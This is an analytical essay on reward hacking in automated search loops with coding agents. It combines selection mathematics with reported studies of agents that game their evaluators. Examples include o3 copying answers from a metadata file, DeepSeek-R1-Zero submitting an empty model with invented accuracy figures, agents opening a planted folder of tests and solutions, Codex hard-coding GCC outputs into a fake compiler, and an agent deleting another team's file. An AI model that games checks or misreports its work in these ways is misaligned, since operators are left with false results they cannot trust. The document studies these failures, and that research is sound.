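More trials also make the loop more likely to find good work, by the same mathematics. If each trial has probability *h* of producing an excellent honest candidate, the loop finds at least one in *n* trials with probability 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. This is why people run such loops, and if no reachable exploit scores higher, every additional trial helps or does no harm.

Suppose each trial has probability *h* of producing an excellent honest candidate and probability ε of producing an exploit that scores higher. The search can still select honest work if the number of trials is well above 1/*h* and well below 1/ε. With *h* = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, a loop of 30 trials has a 96 per cent chance of finding an excellent honest candidate and a 3 per cent chance of finding an exploit. With 3,000 trials, the loop selects an exploit 95 per cent of the time. If exploits are as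 common as excellent honest candidates, no number of trials meets both conditions.

Wahi gives an example with five possible outputs that shows both effects in one search.

| Output | Share of candidates | Evaluator's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The highest scorer's average true value is 0.31 with one candidate. It rises to 0.68 with eight, as outputs b and c displace a, then falls to 0.29 with 100 and 0.10 with 1,000, as d and e replace them. Its average score rises throughout, so the scores can't be used to tell when to stop.

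*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proves under stated conditions that the true value has at most one peak as selection becomes stronger.

This 2025 paper's method for locating the peak needs a sample of candidates whose true value is known, so an operator must do some trustworthy evaluation before choosing how many candidates to generate. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty from the scores of unusual answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy under ordinary selection rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew, while with the penalty it kept rising. The penalty suits tasks whose good answers look familiar, but in a search for new mathematical constructions, the best legitimate candidate may be as unusual as an exploit.

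Honest submissions can also displace exploits that spread by copying. Hu and colleagues added submissions that had passed the strict evaluator to Gemini 3.1 Pro's hard-task chains. Exploits spread when none of these submissions were added, persisted when they made up 36 per cent of the candidates, and faded at 53 and 69 per cent. The researchers' formula had predicted a threshold of about 53 per cent. In a separate experiment, an agent combined the work of four others, one of which had submitted an exploit. The final program was almost never an exploit if an honest candidate had also passed.

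Stopping early helps only if the overrated candidates are rare. In a second version of Wahi's example, the evaluator gives its highest score to output a, which is worthless and makes up half of all candidates. The average true value falls from 0.31 with one candidate to 0.18 with two, and keeps falling as the loop adds more.

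## Cheap trials compared with capable ones

The calculations so far treat every trial alike, but an operator with a fixed budget can often choose between many attempts by a cheap model and a few by an expensive one. According to the fourth premise, the cheap attempts end in a false pass more often. A theorem in testing theory shows when many crude tests beat a few careful ones, but it covers only searches for errors, not searches for correct solutions.

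### Böhme and Paul's efficiency bound

Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, compare random testing with an idealised systematic tester. They divide a program's possible inputs into groups, so that either every input in a group reveals the same error or none reveals any. The random tester picks inputs at random, taking one unit of time for each, and often returns to groups it has already tried. The systematic tester samples each group exactly once, in random order, but spends extra time on analysis before every test. If it finishes, it finds every error, which no practical tool can guarantee.

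One sample settles the matter for its whole group, so a tester's confidence is the share *x* of all inputs that lie in groups it has sampled. For any *x* above about 63 per cent, the systematic tester can reach that confidence first only if each of its tests costs at most about

1 / (*ex* − *ex*²)

times as much as a random test, where *e* is 2.718. For 90 per cent confidence the limit is 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test must take less than 41, however large the program is. For 99 per cent confidence the limit rises to 37 times.

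The limit exists because the random tester slows down over time, while the systematic tester keeps a steady pace. With 100 groups of equal size and systematic tests that take twice as long as random ones, the random tester has covered 55 per cent of the inputs after 80 units of time and the systematic tester 40 per cent. After 160 units both have covered 80 per cent. From then on the systematic tester leads, because the random tester spends most of its time on groups it has already seen.

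The formula describes the kind of program that suits the systematic tester best, where a few large groups hold most of the inputs and the rest are scattered across many tiny groups. With equal groups, the limit for 90 per cent confidence is only 2.6 times as long as a random test takes. Böhme and Paul also found in simulations that the systematic tester had to be significantly faster than the limit suggests.

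They derive a second bound for a tester who wants as many errors as possible in a fixed time *n*. With *k* groups, and *q* as the share of inputs in the smallest group that reveals an error, a systematic test may cost at most

*n* / (*k* [1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ])

times as much as a random one. Suppose 15 of 1,000 equal groups reveal errors and systematic tests again cost twice as much. After 800 units of time, the random tester has found about eight errors and the systematic tester six. They draw level at 12 errors after 1,600 units, and after 2,000 the systematic tester has found all 15 while the random tester is still at 13. Cheap tests therefore have their advantage early in a search.

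The proofs assume that the input space is finite, that the same input always gives the same result, and that the time per test stays constant. They also assume that nobody knows beforehand which groups reveal errors. The bound does not apply to a tester who can guess where to look, such as an agent that reads its evaluator's code, because that tester does not have to go through the groups in random order.

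### Probability per unit of cost

Suppose a trial costs *m* dollars, and *f* and *c* are again the probabilities that it produces a false pass or a correct solution. Each dollar then buys on average *f*/*m* false passes and *c*/*m* correct solutions. The false share of passes is *f*/(*f* + *c*), which does not depend on *m*, so a discount on the same agent buys more trials without changing that share.

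Cheaper trials usually use a weaker model, which also changes *f* and *c*. The table compares two invented agents on one task with a budget of ten dollars. The last two rows apply to a loop that stops at its first pass.

| | Cheap agent | Capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price per trial | $0.10 | $2 |
| Trials for $10 | 100 | 5 |
| Correct solution, per trial | 2% | 50% |
| False pass, per trial | 1% | 5% |
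| Correct solutions per dollar | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| False passes per dollar | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Loop submits correct work | 63% | 89% |
| Loop submits a false pass | 32% | 9% |

The cheap agent is one-fifth as likely to produce a false pass in any one trial, yet the loop that uses it submits false passes more than three times as often. Its correct solutions cost only slightly more than the capable agent's, but its false passes cost a quarter as much. Stroebl and colleagues' comparison of weaker models with GPT-4o fits this pattern. In SpecBench, weaker models also had larger gaps between their scores on visible and held-out tests.

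If the loop instead runs all its trials and false passes outscore honest work, the final result is a false pass 63 per cent of the time with the cheap agent and 23 per cent with the capable one. The capable agent would be the greater risk only if its probability of a false pass rose above about 18 per cent per trial. That could happen with a loophole that takes skill to exploit. For example, the always-equal object in the sorting task requires some knowledge of Python, and the extra trials that a low price allows don't help a model that lacks it.

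*m* should also include the cost of running the evaluator, which can reverse the comparison. If scoring a candidate costs $2, the cheap agent's trials cost $2.10 each and the capable agent's cost $4. Per dollar, the capable agent then produces more than twice as many false passes and about thirteen times as many correct solutions. Fuzzers avoid this problem because their evaluator is a crash detector that costs almost nothing to run. A loop that trains a model for five minutes to score each edit gets little extra search from a cheap agent.

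Böhme and Paul recommend a hybrid that starts with random testing and switches to the systematic method once that method is expected to find more per unit of time. Agent operators could do the same by trying the cheap model first and calling the capable one if it fails. This order makes sense for finding errors, but in a loop that stops at the first pass, a false pass from the cheap model ends the search before the capable model runs. With the agents in the table, 20 cheap trials followed by up to four capable ones submit a false pass 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the capable agent alone.

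### Agents that read the evaluator

A language model looks at whatever files it can open, then proposes what its training has made likely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) records this behavior in agents given realistic jobs, such as cleaning data or searching service logs, with a command line and a Python interpreter. A grader that the agent can't access recomputes the right answer, and fixed rules search the agent's log for exploits.

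In one task, the agent had to extract identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 listed the task directory, noticed a metadata file that held the answers, and copied them in two calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a machine-learning model. It read the script that checks submissions, inferred that the script never loads the model, and submitted an empty model file with invented but plausible accuracy figures. The submission passed every automated check.

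A random tester would need an enormous number of trials to assemble such a submission. Among models that reveal their reasoning, 72 per cent of exploit episodes included an explicit justification, often presenting the shortcut as efficient. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also describes agents that reason openly about fooling the grader.

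Effort also seems to influence an agent's choice within a single trial. Thaman wrote a harder variant of each job, with more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but the same opportunities for exploits. The median honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploit rates rose in all 13 models tested, from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent for o3 and from zero to 1.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Sonnet alone could be chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain increases in all 13 models. An agent's chance of exploiting a loophole in a given trial therefore depends partly on how much work the honest solution takes, whereas a random tester hits a bug equally often whatever else the program can do.

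### Ability and readiness

Some false passes are accidents, like the set candidate in the sorting task. The probability of a deliberate exploit in a given trial is the chance that the agent finds the loophole multiplied by the chance that it uses a loophole it has found. An agent that finds the loophole in half its trials and then uses it one time in fifty has a probability of 1 per cent, as does an agent that finds it in one trial out of fifty and then uses it half the time. If a permissive instruction led both agents to use the loophole whenever they found it, the probability would rise to 50 per cent for the first agent and 2 per cent for the second.

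Researchers can measure a model's ability to find exploits by asking for them outright. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), researchers told three models to pass the checks on 1,860 command-line tasks without solving the tasks. The models could not see the checking code. They succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22 per cent, according to a model that judged each successful run. The researchers reviewed the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no misjudgements. The models found no exploit for the other 78 per cent, although more attempts or access to the code might have changed that.

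Agents' readiness to exploit a loophole is clearest when the loophole is easy to find. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants known shortcuts in synthetic machine-learning tasks. Seven leading agents used them in 57.1 per cent of runs, and they often submitted results that they had recognised as invalid. They had not misunderstood the task, so a more capable model would not necessarily do better.

The rate at which a model exploits one kind of loophole is also a poor estimate of its rate on another. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran four recent models on their own benchmark and two existing ones. ImpossibleBench contains tests that contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by writing special cases for them, and the models did this on 78 to 100 per cent of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another set of programming tasks, they hacked at most 2 per cent. GLM-5.2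 hacked the most of the four models on Roth and colleagues' benchmark but the least on ImpossibleBench.

### The effect of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for outputs that score well, so it may directly teach readiness to exploit loopholes. Thaman compared two models that DeepSeek built from the same pretrained network. DeepSeek-V3, which mainly learned from example answers after pretraining, exploited the tasks in 0.6 per cent of cases (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement alone after pretraining, did so in 13.9 per cent (10.0 to 18.5). The gap appeared in all four families of tasks. At these rates, about 500 independent trials with V3, or about 20 with R1-Zero, give a 95 per cent chance of at least one exploit.

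The comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, as Thaman acknowledges, because everything DeepSeek did after pretraining differed between the two models. V3 was trained on example answers, which may have taught it restraint, and R1-Zero had no such training. Among models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, rates were also higher in those that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning, but these models differed in age, size and training data too.

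Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no recorded exploits on the standard tasks, although Anthropic trained them partly with reinforcement learning. Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 per cent of the tasks and o3 completed 87.9 per cent, yet o3's exploit rate was 11.8 per cent. Two models of nearly equal ability can therefore differ greatly in their readiness to exploit. The zero rate is less reassuring for a long search, because its confidence interval extends to 1.3 per cent. At that rate, 229 trials would have a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one exploit.

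Changing the environment reduced exploits across all the models. Thaman restricted file access, protected the scoring code, made the format checks strict and verified intermediate steps. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. At these average rates, a 95 per cent chance of an exploit would take 373 trials instead of 45.

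### Current rates and long searches

The models in Thaman's study date from 2024 and 2025. More recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models. Each model's score is the share of runs on ordinary tasks in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan gives 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

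*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a press report on the launch, adds rates of 4.1 per cent each for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. That makes at least 125 runs per model. The actual number of runs is probably higher, since 125 equally weighted runs could produce a rate of 4.0 or 4.8 per cent but not 4.1.

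Cheating here includes more than exploiting a score. In one example from Faisal, an agent that had to free space in a shared build cache deleted a file another team was still using. The rates are therefore only a rough guide to how often an agent would exploit an evaluator. If they applied to each trial of a search, and the trials were independent, they would give these results.

| Model | Rate per run | At least one hack in 10 runs | In 100 runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
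|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 55% | 373 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 34% | 98% | 72 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% | almost 100% | 36 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 87% | almost 100% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 4 |

At a rate of 0.8 per cent, 500 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one hack. A rate that low hardly matters to a user who runs the model once, but it does matter to the operator of an overnight search. The estimates are also uncertain: Faisal reports a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5, so it could take anywhere from 37 to 249 runs to reach a 95 per cent chance of at least one hack.

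The table applies the average rate to every task, but the rate may differ between tasks. An average of 0.8 per cent over 25 scenarios could mean that the model cheats in 20 per cent of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Fourteen runs of that one scenario would have a 95 per cent chance of including a hack, while no number of runs would produce one in the others. An operator who faced one of the 25 scenarios at random would then have a 4 per cent chance of seeing a hack after 100 runs, compared with 55 per cent if the average applied to every scenario.

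The higher the average cheating rate, the more scenarios the cheating must be spread across. No scenario's rate can exceed 100 per cent, so an average of 62.8 per cent requires cheating in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios, while 4.1 per cent requires it in only two. Five repetitions also can't establish that a scenario's rate is zero, because a model that cheats in 45 per cent of its runs still has a 5 per cent chance of five clean ones. To predict the outcome of a long search, an operator needs many runs on that specific task, not an average over other tasks.

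Trials also stop being independent when later agents can see earlier work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated with an empty record of teammates' submissions. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. Suppose each trial has Astra's 0.8 per cent chance of producing a hack until the shared record contains one, and a 94 per cent chance afterwards. The chance of at least one hack in 100 trials is still 55 per cent, but the expected number of hacks rises from fewer than one to about 30.

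Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. In Vaid's experiments, 34 per cent of agents still cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. Among agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those who had earlier seen an empty record. Agents in a loop may therefore learn the exploit from rejected candidates shown to them as a warning.

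### Prompts against hacks they do not name

The easiest way to make an agent less ready to cheat is to tell it not to. An operator can forbid a known loophole, but the dangerous loopholes in a long search are the ones nobody has noticed, so the instruction has to work without naming them.

Roth and colleagues tested this on 89 command-line tasks. To the agent's files they added an "admin" folder containing the reference solution and the tests, as if someone had left it there by mistake. File watchers recorded every access. Five models attempted all the tasks under five prompts, and the table shows the share of runs in which the agent opened the solution or the tests.

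| Model | No warning | Avoid any unintended solution | Avoid a possible information leak | Do not open solutions or tests | Do not read the admin folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

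The general warning, which names no hack, roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose, but with fewer than 90 runs per prompt, the increase could be chance. Halving the rate only about doubles the number of runs needed to produce a hack. For Claude Opus 5, a 95 per cent chance of at least one hack would take nine independent runs without a warning, 16 with the general warning, and 129 with the hint about an information leak. However, the operator must already suspect a leak to write that hint.

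The watchers miss any exploit that does not involve the planted folder, so Roth and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound on hacking. But an agent can read the tests and still do the task properly, so the rates are not a lower bound on false passes. Claude Opus 5 read the tests in one unwarned run, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid reading them, so some unwarned agents may have thought they were allowed to.

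Explicit prohibitions can also leave loopholes. GLM-5.2 had been told not to read the folder's contents, but it ran the scripts inside, and its reasoning treated running them as different from reading them. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent overall but rose in four models. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the machines that ran the test.

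## What happens in agent loops as the search gets longer

A cheating rate from separate runs is a poor guide to a loop in which every trial builds on earlier ones. Weco AI, the company behind AIDE, has followed such loops step by step in two studies. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) is the earlier and shorter one, and SpecBench, the second, reprints it as an appendix.

### Visible and real gains over 100 steps

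In the first study, the agent tried to improve one score while the researchers kept a second, more realistic score hidden from it. On 43 tasks from KernelBench, the agent rewrote a GPU kernel, a small program that runs one neural network operation on a graphics processor. The visible score was the kernel's speedup when it ran alone. For the hidden score, the researchers inserted the kernel into programs that train whole models and measured training speed. On ten tasks from ALE-Bench, which contains contest problems such as scheduling and packing, the visible score came from a limited set of test cases and the hidden score came from the full hidden set.

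Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted every task three times in each version of the experiment, using a 100-step tree search. The study counts an optimisation as reward hacking if it improves the visible score but not the real one. By that definition, 73.8 per cent of the kernel optimisations and 46.8 per cent of the algorithm optimisations were hacks. In the plain version of the search, Opus 4.5 hacked most often on kernels (84.0 per cent) and GPT-5.1-Codex least often (70.5 per cent), but GPT-5.1-Codex had the largest gap between visible and real gains.

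On the kernel tasks, the problem grew as the search got longer. The share of tasks with a visible speedup exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 points at step 100. The researchers suggest that most of the legitimate gains come in the early steps and that later steps increasingly yield candidates that only look faster, as one would expect when selecting by score.

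The difference at step 100 is 16 points below the overall hacking rate of 73.8 per cent, so the two figures don't fully agree. Both can be correct if they cover different sets of runs, or if many kernels sped up training without being faster on their own, which is unlikely.

### Two points and many curves

Fuzzing's law about new finds predicts a constant gain for each doubling of effort. Going from 10 steps to 100 is about 3.3 doublings, so the kernel result is an average gain of about 9.5 points per doubling. But two measurements can't show whether the gain is constant, because many curves fit both. The table compares two such curves.

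| Steps | Constant gain per doubling | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 26% |
| 32 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 58% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 58% |

The last column shows the result if about 58 per cent of the tasks have a loophole the agent can reach, each step has a 6 per cent chance of finding it, and the other tasks have none. In that case, extending the search to 1,000 steps spoils no more tasks. With a constant gain, the same extension would spoil about three quarters of the remaining tasks, and the total would pass 100 per cent at about 2,200 steps, so the gain has to shrink before then.

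The two data points rule out the simplest model, in which every task has the same chance of a hack at every step. That chance would have to be about 3 per cent to reach 26.4 per cent after 10 steps, and the share of tasks hacked after 100 steps would be 95 per cent. Either some kernels are much easier to fake than others, or later steps mostly repeat earlier ideas.

The percentages also count exploited tasks rather than distinct loopholes, which are the species in the fuzzing law. A kernel task counts once no matter how many ways the agent has found to exploit its timer, so the curve, like the LibFuzzer crash data, shows only how first finds accumulate over many evaluators. To test the law itself, researchers would have to run the same agent many times on one task, with budgets of 10, 20, 40, 80 steps and so on, and count the distinct loopholes at each budget.

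Theory also doesn't determine how true performance changes as selection on an imperfect score gets stronger. Wahi points out that true performance may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

### Loopholes, weak kernels and luck

A gap between visible and real scores can appear without a loophole. Some of the edits that the first Weco study describes clearly exploit one. An agent can turn off gradient calculation, which a model needs to learn but an isolated speed test may not check, or write a kernel that works only for a few input sizes. Other kernels are legitimate but make no difference to training time. If an operation takes 2 per cent of training time, a kernel that runs it twice as fast shortens training by at most 1 per cent, and a small slowdown elsewhere in the program can cancel that gain. The study would count this kernel as a hack too.

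On the algorithm tasks, honest tuning can produce the same pattern. When 100 heuristics are scored on a limited set of test cases, the top score reflects both the heuristic's quality and luck. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) notes that in an evolutionary loop, the risk of picking an overrated candidate depends on the total number of candidates evaluated, so spreading the same number of evaluations over more generations doesn't necessarily reduce it.

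A gap between score and true value can be harmless. In an example from Wahi, the evaluator adds the same constant to every candidate's true value. All the scores are too high, but the ranking is perfect, so a longer search never makes the result worse on average. The kernel study's measure is less vulnerable to this objection because it measures whether there was any real gain. It still can't distinguish a kernel that exploited the timer from one whose apparent gain didn't hold up for other reasons.

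### Self-critique during the search

Weco also tried a step called retrospection, in which the model reviewed the search history, including code changes and scores, and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If the model judged that it was, a warning went into later prompts, but the evaluator stayed the same. The researchers triggered these reviews at random after 10, 15 or 20 per cent of steps, or whenever the visible score reached a new best.

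| When the agent reviewed its search | Hacking rate, kernels | Hacking rate, algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15 per cent of steps appeared to help with kernels while reviewing 10 or 20 per cent did not, and it is hard to see why. Each kernel figure covers up to 387 runs, so drops of 17 to 19 points are large for chance alone, but runs on the same task resemble one another, which makes the effective sample smaller. The algorithm figures come from only ten tasks. Even so, reviewing after each new best score had the lowest rate on kernels and the highest on algorithms, so an operator could not choose a setting on one kind of task and trust it on another.

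### Single features and combinations

SpecBench, published in May 2026, uses whole programs instead of kernels. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent receives a written specification, starter code with empty functions, and visible tests that mostly check one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine those features. Each task has on average 59 visible and 93 held-out tests, and Zhao and colleagues wrote a reference program for each task that passes both sets.

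They ran three coding agents: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models, including versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. An outer loop selected which program the agent worked on next, using AIDE's tree search, linear refinement, or the autoresearch rule of keeping the best version so far.

Nearly all the agents eventually passed almost all the visible tests, so they differed on the held-out tests. The worst gaps grew with the size of the program. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks whose reference program has fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those with more than 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap, the level that one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code, though size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that the number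 of possible interactions between features grows much faster than the number of features, while the visible tests keep pace only with the features.

This trend looks like the fuzzing law because the gain is constant each time the quantity on the horizontal axis is multiplied by a fixed factor, but here that quantity is the size of the job. The trend doesn't show what happens when the agent gets more trials at the same job.

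Weaker models had larger gaps between visible and held-out results. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and found that visible results were almost identical across the range, while held-out results fell steadily towards the weaker end. When they sorted the programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the bad programs missed edge cases or had features that worked separately but not together, and weaker models produced more of the programs whose features didn't work together. For these failures at least, the trend supports the view that a cheap model yields more false passes because it makes more mistakes, even if it is no more likely to cheat.

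The choice of search strategy mattered less than the model, and no strategy was safest for every agent. With Codex, tree search gave the best held-out score and autoresearch gave the largest gap, but with OpenCode, tree search gave the largest gap. Even with a leading model, Claude Code had a gap of between 43 and 48 points under all three strategies.

### More steps on the same program

Zhao and colleagues then tracked the gap at each step. The typical gap, averaged over the middle half of the runs, never disappeared. It started lower for Codex and Claude Code than for OpenCode, then rose clearly in the later steps. It also rose in the later steps for both tree search and linear refinement, but stayed flatter for autoresearch. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap stayed large throughout and often grew.

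Part of this rise comes from how the gap is measured. The search begins with empty functions that pass almost nothing, so the gap begins near zero. A program that passes 50 per cent of the visible tests and 45 per cent of the held-out ones has a gap of 5 points. If further work raises these figures to 100 and 80, the gap quadruples to 20 points, even though the program is far better. Only a fall in the held-out score would show that more search had done damage, and the gap can rise whether that score rises or falls. Zhao and colleagues conclude that longer search gives agents more chances both to improve a program and to find a false pass, and that the balance depends on how well the visible tests match real use.

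These searches were also short by the standards of fuzzing. Each step could last ten minutes, or twenty for compilers, and a tree search usually finished in two to four hours, enough time for a few dozen steps.

The cost of a run varied much more than its length.

| Agent | Runs | Average time per run | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 596 | 1.5 hours | $51 |
| Claude Code | 516 | 1.5 hours | $3.20 |
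| OpenCode | 800 | 1.2 hours | $2 |

The paper attributes the difference to Codex's higher price per token. The paper's stated total of 2,046 runs and $38,904 is larger than the sum of the three agents' figures, so it must include runs missing from the breakdown. At two or three dollars per run, an operator could afford hundreds of runs on one task and keep the one with the best visible score. Almost every run ends with a near-perfect visible score, so choosing by that score would be close to random with respect to the held-out tests.

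### Adding combinations to the visible tests

If agents neglect combinations of features because no visible test contains them, adding tests that do should help. Zhao and colleagues tried this in two stages, first adding visible tests that combine several features and then others about as difficult as the held-out ones. They kept the held-out suite the same throughout.

On the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 when the first combinations appeared, but on the C compiler it rose by 25 points. The researchers say the agent struggled to meet the larger suite's conflicting requirements because the compiler's parts depend so closely on one another. The gap barely changed on several other tasks.

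The improvement on the database task is less certain than it looks, because the task has only 11 held-out tests and three of them are worth 27 points. This is less of a concern for the compiler task, which has 299. Harder visible tests can also shrink the gap between visible and held-out scores by lowering the visible score, without improving the program. An author who adds tests should therefore compare held-out scores before and after, rather than only the gap, and should expect improvement mainly where the agent could have done the work but had no signal that it was needed.

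### Two C compilers

The compiler task also produced SpecBench's clearest case of selection against honest work. During one tree search, Codex wrote a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. Later in that search, it ran the visible test programs through GCC, the standard compiler already installed on the machine, and stored the outputs in the 2,900-line lookup table. This version computes a fingerprint of the program it receives, looks up the stored answer and produces code that prints it. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

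AIDE returned the lookup table, as its rule requires. The search had already found a poor but real compiler, but further trials produced the table, which scored higher. If the loop had stopped before the table appeared, the user would have received the compiler.

Zhao and colleagues contrast this with Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote, by their account under continuous human supervision. Its developers tested it against the GCC torture suite, a collection of more than 900 difficult C programs, and it passes them all. Nobody had optimised it for SpecBench, where it passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the held-out ones. That gap is 14.5 points, compared with a median gap of 55 points for the autonomous tree searches on the same task.

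The compiler failed about 50 held-out tests, nearly all of them from one group of 61. The tests in that group contain invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice or one that passes three values to a function that takes two. A C compiler should reject these programs, but this one compiled them without reporting an error. The torture suite contains only valid programs and checks that they give the right results, so neither the model nor its supervisors had any sign of the fault.

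The case is better evidence of a blind spot in the tests than of reward hacking, though Zhao and colleagues take it to show that reward hacking also affects careful development under supervision. Accepting invalid programs did not help the compiler pass the tests. Adding a few invalid programs to the tests would have exposed the problem and given the agent a reason to fix it, while a longer search against the torture suite would have done neither.

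The same blind spot probably inflates the autonomous agents' gaps. The 61 tests make up a fifth of the held-out suite, while the visible tests cover ordinary language features. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but rejected nothing would have a gap of about 20 points without exploiting any loophole.

### A search that reduced hacking

Weco's next study, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. In it, an outer agent rewrote the program that controlled an inner agent, which searched for solutions to machine-learning and programming tasks, guided by visible scores. Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and kept only the seven that made the inner agent's solutions do better on held-out data.

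The researchers then tested the successive versions on kernel tasks that had played no part in the selection, again inserting each kernel into training programs. The original version hacked in 55 per cent of 38 combinations of kernel and training program (about 21 cases). The version after 47 rewrites hacked in 39 per cent (about 15), as did a version that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final version hacked in 32 per cent (about 12), only about three fewer cases than the engineers' version.

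The outer search was long, but the agent it produced hacked less, so more search does not always mean more hacking. The most likely reason is that the outer loop selected on results the inner agent could not see. The study does not settle whether hacking still grows during the inner search, because it compared all the versions under the same step limit. Srikanth and colleagues also can't tell which rewrites reduced the hacking. The final version reminds the model in every coding prompt that a hidden test will follow, and it spreads its effort over five approaches instead of always improving the top scorer. It also has a rule that penalises suspiciously high scores, but replaying the runs showed that this rule never changed which candidate won.

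One of the rewrites changed how the evaluator behaved. The scoring script for one task crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the final version contains a patch that prevents the crash. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. The repair was sensible, but it also shows that a candidate was able to change how it was scored, and a later change of this kind could inflate the score.

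### Planted shortcuts in data

Kernels and compilers can fail for many reasons, so it is useful to also study tasks where the shortcut is known in advance. *BAITBENCH*, from August 2026, provides three tasks in which the agent must predict a target from a table of numbers. In one, many rows come from the same source, such as a single user, and the agent can look up that source's average instead of predicting anything. In another, every test row has near-copies in the training data with the same answer. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so there is nothing to learn. Testing solutions on a hidden data set without the shortcuts shows which ones are genuine.

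The agents worked in a loop modelled on autoresearch until their time ran out. Two language models judging the results found reward hacking in 82.5 per cent of runs on shared sources, 72.5 per cent on near-copies and 16.3 per cent on coin flips. Among the seven models tested, the rates ran from 20.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 50.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 62.2. Kimi's rate is low partly because it logged no experiments in more than half its runs. In the rest, its rate was 46.8 per cent.

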